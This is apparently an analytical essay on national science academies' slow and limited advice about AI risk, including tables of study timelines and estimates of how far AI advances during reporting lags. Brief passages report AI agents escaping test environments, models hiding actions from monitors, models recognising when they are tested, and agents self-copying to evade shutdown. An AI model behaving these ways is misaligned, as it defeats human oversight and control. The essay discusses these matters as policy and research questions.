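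Politicians have also taken up the subject. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a group of 11 British MPs from three parties, published *Guardrails for growth*. The committee wrote that AI agents had "broken out of test environments" and got into government systems. It also wrote that British regulation lacks, among other things, enforceable containment of AI systems during development and a power to stop them.

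But most of this work dates only from 2025 and 2026, so it does not explain why academies said little about the subject earlier. Bengio also has a leading role in all the main expert panels, so a government that wants an independent check on their conclusions needs a body led by other people.

The US academies have provided such a check before. In 2001 the White House asked them to review the IPCC's conclusions about global warming. A committee of 11 did little new research, answered within about a month, and broadly agreed with the IPCC. Its answer was useful because the president's advisers could not easily dismiss their own national academy as a foreign or political body. A similar review of Bengio's report would take far less work than a new assessment, but no academy appears to have published one.

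### Doubt about the risk itself

Many academy members may think the danger is small, or that talking about it does harm. Smith, then president of the Royal Society, gave the clearest example in 2023, writing of risks that "may, or may not, emerge" and of hype that distracts people from known problems. The Leopoldina's three-author discussion paper and the G7 academies' 2019 statement were similarly dismissive. These remarks span different countries and several years, so the attitude is evidently not confined to one academy.

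Many AI researchers have shared some of these doubts. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for a report it published in March 2025. About three-quarters thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. Someone who believes this has less reason to worry about losing control of such a system soon. The belief depends on the pace of progress, and according to the mathematicians' letter, that pace changed within a few months of 2026.

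No academy seems to have published a survey of its members on this question, so nobody knows whether Smith's view or that of the 42 mathematicians is closer to the typical Fellow's. Academies have also acknowledged the risk in writing, as the Royal Academy of Engineering and the three other British academies did after the Bletchley Park summit.

Members' doubt about the risk explains more of the record than most of the other explanations. It would apply to the Royal Society, which needs no sponsor, and to the years before the American cuts. It would also explain why academies are willing to mention the risk in a joint statement but not to spend a year studying it. However, the evidence for it is mostly a few remarks by prominent people, and a president's opinion may influence an academy's programme more than the opinions of its other members.

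Doubt is also a weak reason not to investigate. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for British MPs, describes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how to reduce them, but legislators still have to make decisions. If most academy members have good reasons to think the danger is small, publishing those reasons would help legislators at least as much as a warning would.

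### The case for restraint

Some people think the academies have been right to hold back. The Princeton researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire from thousands of past fires, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. People forecasting an AI catastrophe have no past cases to count and no comparable theory. They have to rely on personal judgement, which the surveys show varies greatly with the wording of a question, and an academy that published a number would make that judgement look more reliable than it is.

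An academy also has more to lose than an individual scientist. Governments listen to it on vaccines and climate partly because it seldom has to withdraw its claims. If it warned of an AI catastrophe that did not come, people who already distrust scientific institutions would remember the warning for years. Work on ordinary failures may also do more good. Someone trying to keep a faulty AI system from bringing down a power grid can use the US study of safety-critical machine learning now, and some of its methods, such as detecting when a system is outside its competence, might also help with more powerful systems.

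These are good reasons to avoid a confident prediction and probably to avoid giving any single probability. They apply equally to confident reassurance, which academies have sometimes given. The 2019 Australian forecast that general AI was decades or centuries away had no better basis than the estimates Kapoor and Narayanan criticise. The US academy's 1975 report shows that reassurance, too, can damage an institution's reputation.

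Academies can also study the subject while being cautious in their conclusions. A committee could leave out extinction and ask narrower questions that can be answered. How often do the most capable models hide what they are doing from the people monitoring them? If an agent has copied itself to rented computers in several countries, who has the legal authority to shut them all down, and how long would it take? Engineers could investigate the first question in a laboratory, and officials could explore the second through exercises like those they run for cyberattacks.

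## How long academy studies take, and how far AI moves meanwhile

An academy's advice can be out of date by the time it is released, for two reasons. The academy and its sponsor usually agree on the question before the study begins, and the question can go out of date while the study runs. The report also leaves out any findings that appear between its evidence cut-off and its release. A committee can therefore take three years and still use recent research, while one that finishes within weeks may wait months for a ministry to publish its report.

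### Eight documents and their dates

The table gives dates for eight academy documents on AI. A dash means that the academy does not appear to have published the date.

| Document | Request or start | Committee at work | Evidence cut-off | Release | Months from start to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US study of AI and work | January 2021 | — | — | November 2024 | 46 |
| US study of safety-critical machine learning | 2022 | By July 2024 | End of 2024 | October 2025 | 34 to 45 |
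| US study of AI in the life sciences | October 2023 | August 2024 | October 2024 or later | March 2025 | 17 |
| US consultation on cybersecurity | — | — | — | June 2026 | — |
| Royal Society report on machine learning | November 2015 | — | — | April 2017 | 17 |
| EU evidence review of AI in science | July 2023 | October 2023 | About January 2024 | April 2024 | 9 |
| G7 academies' statement on data security | About May 2024 | — | January 2025 or later | May 2025 | About 12 |
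| Australian rapid report on generative AI | February 2023 | — | March 2023 at the latest | June 2023 | 4 |

Several of these dates are estimates. The US National Academies put a year in each project's code, and the code 22-01 suggests that *Using Machine Learning in Safety-Critical Applications* began in 2022. Its committee must have existed by 11 July 2024, when a member resigned. The life sciences committee held its last public meeting in October 2024 but may have added later research. The G7 academies described their 2025 statements as a year's work, and the one on data security cites a report from January 2025.

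A report's publication year can also make its evidence seem newer than it is. Kearney lists the study of AI and work as a 2025 publication, but the academies released the text in November 2024. Of the eight documents, only the safety-critical study appears to state its cut-off date for evidence plainly. Other committees could do the same in one sentence so that readers would know how much has happened since.

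The US academies do not seem to publish an average length for their studies, but the website PolicyRisk says a typical one takes 18 to 24 months. This is a rough guide at best, since the same page is wrong about how the Federal Advisory Committee Act has been applied to the academies. It says courts have exempted academy committees from the Act, but a federal appeals court applied the Act to one in 1997, and Congress responded by adding section 15.

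A recent study on another subject falls within the range. Two aircraft collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport in January 2025, and the academies published their assessment in November 2026, less than 22 months later. The Air Force study of human-AI teams took nine months, but on a schedule the academies called accelerated.

The formal steps account for little of this time. According to the National Academies' *Provide Comments on a Project* page, the public has 20 calendar days to comment on a provisional committee, and the comment period reopens if members join later. Two comment periods would add less than six weeks to a three-year study. The rest of the time probably goes to finding a sponsor, agreeing on the task, gathering evidence, and arranging meetings of volunteers who have other jobs.

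### Turning a lag into AI progress

A report's lag is the time between its evidence cut-off and its release. If a measure of AI progress changes by a factor of *g* each year, then over a lag of *L* months it changes by a factor of *g* raised to the power *L*/12.

According to the National Academies, the safety-critical committee called its study a snapshot of knowledge "as of the end of 2024". They list its release date as 22 October 2025, which is 295 days, or about 9.7 months, later.

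The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a score that cost $8 to reach when the committee stopped taking evidence would have cost about $1 when the study was published 9.7 months later (13^(9.7/12) ≈ 8).

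The exact release date makes only a modest difference. A National Academies feature story dated 20 October already discussed "the new report" and a recent webinar about it, so some readers may have seen the text earlier. At Epoch AI's rate, a lag one month shorter would reduce the eightfold fall to about 6.4-fold.

The choice of test matters more, because costs fall faster on some tests than on others. Epoch AI also reported that the cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. That is a 750-fold fall, or at least 80-fold a year. At that rate, the cost would have dropped about 35-fold during the study's lag.

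Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The length of these tasks had therefore at least tripled in a year. At a rate of tripling every year, agents that could handle ten-minute tasks at the cut-off could handle about 24-minute tasks by the release 9.7 months later.

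Good contacts with developers do not remove the lag. The National Academies list Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, among those who briefed the safety-critical committee. Kaplan may have known more about the newest models than had been published, but the committee could use only what it learned before its cut-off.

People keep reading a report long after its release. By early December 2026, the safety-critical study's evidence was 23 months old. If Epoch AI's rate held, the cost of achieving a given score had fallen about 140-fold by then. If the length of tasks that programming agents could reliably finish had tripled every year, it would have grown from ten minutes to about 80. Agents now often finish tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. "Often" is a weaker standard than "reliably", so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that progress in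 2026 was faster than the earlier trend.

### Why a better score does not make a finding wrong

An eightfold fall in cost lets more people afford an existing ability, but it does not mean that the best model makes fewer mistakes. The fall therefore matters for a finding about who can misuse AI, because a small gang may now be able to afford an attack that only governments once could. It has much less effect on a finding that nobody can verify how a neural network will behave.

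AI agents have improved at longer programming tasks, but an agent that can write software for an hour may be no better at recognising a pedestrian in fog. An improvement like this can make a finding out of date only if the finding depended on the ability that improved.

When a finding does concern a measurable limit, how long it is likely to stay true depends on how far AI was from the limit and how quickly it is improving. The number of years until AI reaches the limit is the logarithm of the gap divided by the logarithm of the yearly improvement. Suppose a study's draft said that agents could not complete an hour's programming, at a time when they could manage ten-minute tasks. The gap is sixfold, so with a threefold improvement each year the claim would stay true for about 20 months. If the study took two years to publish, the claim would be false by the time it appeared.

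The safety-critical committee's main comparison had a far larger margin. The committee put the error rate of the best image classifier at 30 million times the level that safety engineers commonly require. Even if errors fell tenfold every year, closing that gap would take about seven and a half years, so one good year in machine learning will not make the comparison obsolete.

This method assumes that AI improves at a steady rate, which it has not always done. The method also does not work for abilities that nobody measures. It is still a useful check before a committee publishes a claim about what AI cannot do.

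### Which findings age fastest

The five findings of the safety-critical study show that parts of a single report can go out of date at different rates. The table sorts the findings by what would make each one outdated.

| Finding | What it mainly describes | What would make it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| S-1: Safety engineers and machine learning researchers work in different ways | Two professions | Shared standards and training |
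| S-2: Machine learning matches or exceeds people in many tasks but brings new risks | Current technology | Better models, which make "many" an understatement |
| S-3: Components fall short of safety standards and need redesign | A current limit and an engineering requirement | Components with verified accuracy, though the requirement would remain |
| S-4: Safe use needs a new engineering discipline | A proposal for research and training | The establishment of that discipline |
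| S-5: Existing guidance is not enough | Laws and standards | New rules and testing methods |

Claims about what models cannot do generally become outdated fastest. The biology committee's broadest statement about new viruses held for about six months, and the Air Force committee's doubts about AI in new situations also look too strong now. Writers often qualify such claims with words like "currently" and "at present". The National Academies, for instance, used "thus far" when describing how hard it is to trace foundation models' outputs. Anyone reading the study in 2028 would need to check each such claim against newer evidence.

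Engineering principles last longer because they do not depend on how good a component is. The committee distinguished average accuracy from accuracy where errors are most dangerous, and it argued for backup channels. Both points will still matter when average accuracy is much higher. Thomas Dietterich, a committee member, told the National Academies that training data should come from the places where a machine will work, and that will remain good advice.

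But principles can become less useful if the systems they apply to change. George Pappas, who chaired the committee, explained that safety engineers restrict the conditions in which a system operates, while machine learning researchers try to build models that work everywhere. A warehouse operator can follow the engineers' approach by keeping a robot inside a marked area. A company selling a general-purpose agent has no such boundary to draw, because customers buy the agent for the range of tasks it can do. The principle remains true, but to apply it, the company would first have to decide which tasks to exclude.

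Recent American experience suggests that advice about institutions can become outdated quickly. In discussing Finding S-5, the National Academies praised the work of the AI Safety Institute at the US standards agency NIST as one of several "important first steps". The government had renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, four months before the study came out. The life sciences committee had given the institute a leading role in its plan to watch for dangerous capabilities only three months before the name changed.

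An election caused this change, not an advance in AI. A committee can partly protect its advice against elections by describing the job as well as the office. If a recommendation names only the AI Safety Institute, later readers have to work out who has inherited the task. It would survive a reorganisation if it also said that a public body with access to unreleased models should test them for biological risks.

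### Rapid consultations

The US National Academies already use rapid expert consultations to address urgent questions, as in the cybersecurity paper of June 2026. They describe the initiative behind that paper as a way to convene experts and provide "timely, high-quality" products. They did not publish a start date, so outsiders cannot tell how timely the paper was.

The format's best-known drawback is that it excludes policy recommendations, but a slower study may have the same limit. According to the National Academies, the safety-critical committee's charge said that it could offer findings and conclusions but "will not provide recommendations". The sponsor therefore waited three years or more for a report that, like a consultation, could not include recommendations.

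A consultation has less authority than a committee study and draws on a smaller range of expertise. Three authors can cover cybersecurity well but will miss things that a committee of 12 would notice. The National Academies also require an existing body of evidence, which excludes some of the most urgent questions about new AI systems.

Slow publication wastes the time saved by writing quickly. The Australian experts wrote their 2023 rapid report in under two months, but publishing it took at least as long as writing it. At Epoch AI's rate, the cost of a given AI ability falls by about a third in two months. A sponsor could avoid this delay by agreeing in advance to publish the report within a week of receiving it.

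### Regular updates

The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* took longer to produce than some academy work. Bengio and colleagues began planning it in February 2025 and published it a year later, whereas the European academies took nine months to review AI in science. The report's advantage is that it is followed by new editions, and the team also published two short updates between the first and second editions, in October and November 2025.

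Publishing new editions regularly can keep a report's evidence more current than completing each study faster. If people consult a report evenly until a new one replaces it, the average age of its evidence when they read it is the lag plus half the time between editions. Suppose people use the safety-critical study for five years. Its lag was 0.8 years, so its evidence will be 3.3 years old on average when they read it. Halving the lag would reduce this only to 2.9 years, while keeping the same lag but publishing a new edition every two years would reduce it to 1.8.

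An academy could keep a study current without redoing all of it. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* opens with a one-page list of developments since the previous edition. In it, Bengio and colleagues note that models now more often recognise when someone is testing them, which makes tests before release less reliable. An academy that had recommended such tests in 2024 would want its readers to know this, and could publish a similar one-page update.

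Updates need permanent staff, though. Bengio's report lists 14 people in its secretariat. The safety-critical study lists five staff, all of whom also worked for the academies' computer science board. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $309,441 for that study. A short update should cost much less, but each one would need funding. The US academies' recent loss of staff and contracts makes regular updates harder to arrange.

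A quick two-page update also cannot go through months of review, so it will have less authority than the report it amends. An academy could deal with this by stating which parts of the original still stand and which the update only calls into question.

### Standing committees

An existing committee can skip the months a new one needs to recruit members and check them for conflicts of interest. The US academies are setting up a committee on AI in science. *Call for Experts* (2026), from COSSA, an association of social science organisations, says the committee will examine how AI challenges the norms of research, including reproducibility and peer review. It will hold public sessions, and a small group of experts will write issue papers on problems and opportunities. The academies accepted suggestions for experts until 30 September 2026.

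These plans should produce discussion faster than a new study could. But COSSA mentions no consensus report, and an issue paper that identifies challenges is not an agreed conclusion about what to do. The committee's subject is the integrity of science, so it will not fill the gap on loss of control.

A similar committee on frontier models could meet every few months, question developers and keep a public list of earlier academy findings that need revision. But members who meet the same companies for years may come to share their views. They may also become attached to their own first conclusions, which a new committee could reject without embarrassment. Fixed terms would help with both problems but would require more frequent recruiting.

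### Narrower questions

The safety-critical committee's charge, posted on the National Academies' project page, contained 17 questions in eight groups. They ranged from the core principles of trustworthy systems to how "today's" models compare with the robustness that engineers expect. The core principles change over decades, but the comparison can change in months. Because the academies put both questions in one report, they held the comparison until the answer on principles was also ready.

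They could have split the work into a short yearly paper on how robust current models are and a longer study on how to design a safe machine around an imperfect component. The yearly paper would need little new debate about method because the measurements would stay the same.

Studies of narrow questions also miss connections between topics. The biology committee left out general-purpose chatbots, and the most important later evidence was about them. If an academy divides AI into ten short papers, it should ask someone to look for risks that no single paper covers, such as a chatbot that helps a novice use a specialist design tool.

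### AI-assisted evidence review

Committees could use AI to search the literature, summarise papers and check references, but this would probably save less time than expected. The European working group spent about four of its nine months on its review, including workshops. If AI had halved that stage, the report would still have taken about seven months, because people would still have needed to agree on the task, discuss the evidence and answer reviewers.

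A faster search would not shorten the lag by itself either, since drafting and review come after the cut-off. To include newer evidence, a committee would have to search again just before release and change text its reviewers had already read. A small accident in November 2026 shows the danger.

The US academies planned to release a report on correcting errors in the scientific literature on 19 November. They postponed it when they learned that some of its references gave the wrong first names for authors. According to the National Academies' *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026), the cited works were real and relevant. The academies had checked the citations earlier in the year, but staff added more while revising in response to peer review, and nobody checked those before publication.

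The errors were minor, and the academies rechecked every citation and set a new release date of 24 November. A complete check was worth the five-day delay, and software could do most of this work every time a draft changes. But the episode also suggests that adding new evidence late is risky, because a misread result could slip in after review just as a misspelt name can, and it would be harder to notice and do more damage.

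The National Academies also ran an AI-detection tool on the report, which flagged nothing. This is weak evidence that people wrote the report, because such tools miss some machine-written text and mislabel some human writing. But the academies evidently expected readers to wonder whether AI had written it, and an academy that uses AI openly will have to explain who checked its work. A person should read every source on which a committee's conclusion depends, however the committee found it.

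### The case for taking longer

Academies spend some of the time in a study removing mistakes. The National Academies warn that a draft "may change in important ways" before it passes review. If they published early versions, a minister might act on a claim that the committee later dropped, and a newspaper would be unlikely to report the correction as prominently as the original claim.

Delay can also help a committee study the right technology. At the typical pace of 18 to 24 months, the study of AI and work would have come out between July 2022 and January 2023, shortly before or after ChatGPT's release, and could have included almost nothing about it. The study took 46 months, so the committee could consider generative AI. This was luck, but it means that a faster process would not always have produced more current advice.

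Two years may matter little when a subject changes slowly. In the press release for their Reagan National Airport study, *Stronger Aviation Safety Management and Collision Protections Needed*, the National Academies wrote that some of the hazards remained nearly two years after the collision. Their advice was still useful because the airspace had not changed fundamentally. The same is largely true of the engineering parts of the AI studies.

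Slow work may also make advice more acceptable. The Stimson Center's *Applying Social and Behavioral Sciences to Human Security Needs* suggests that the search for consensus partly explains why Americans in research and policy have trusted the academies for more than 150 years. This is plausible, but the effect of consensus is hard to separate from that of the members' reputation and the academies' official charter. For AI, the argument is strongest when a government wants to impose rules that companies will challenge. A court or a hostile legislature will find it easier to dismiss three experts' views than a reviewed conclusion signed by people from both industry and universities.

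Closer contact with governments could make slow advice more useful without changing how a committee reaches its conclusions. INGSA (2023), an international network for science advice to governments, reports that participants at an April 2017 workshop on academies in Auckland described several ways of engaging policymakers that had not compromised independence or rigour. People who work with academies have an interest in believing this. But an official who must decide something about AI before a US committee publishes its final report can already read the evidence in the committee's public file.
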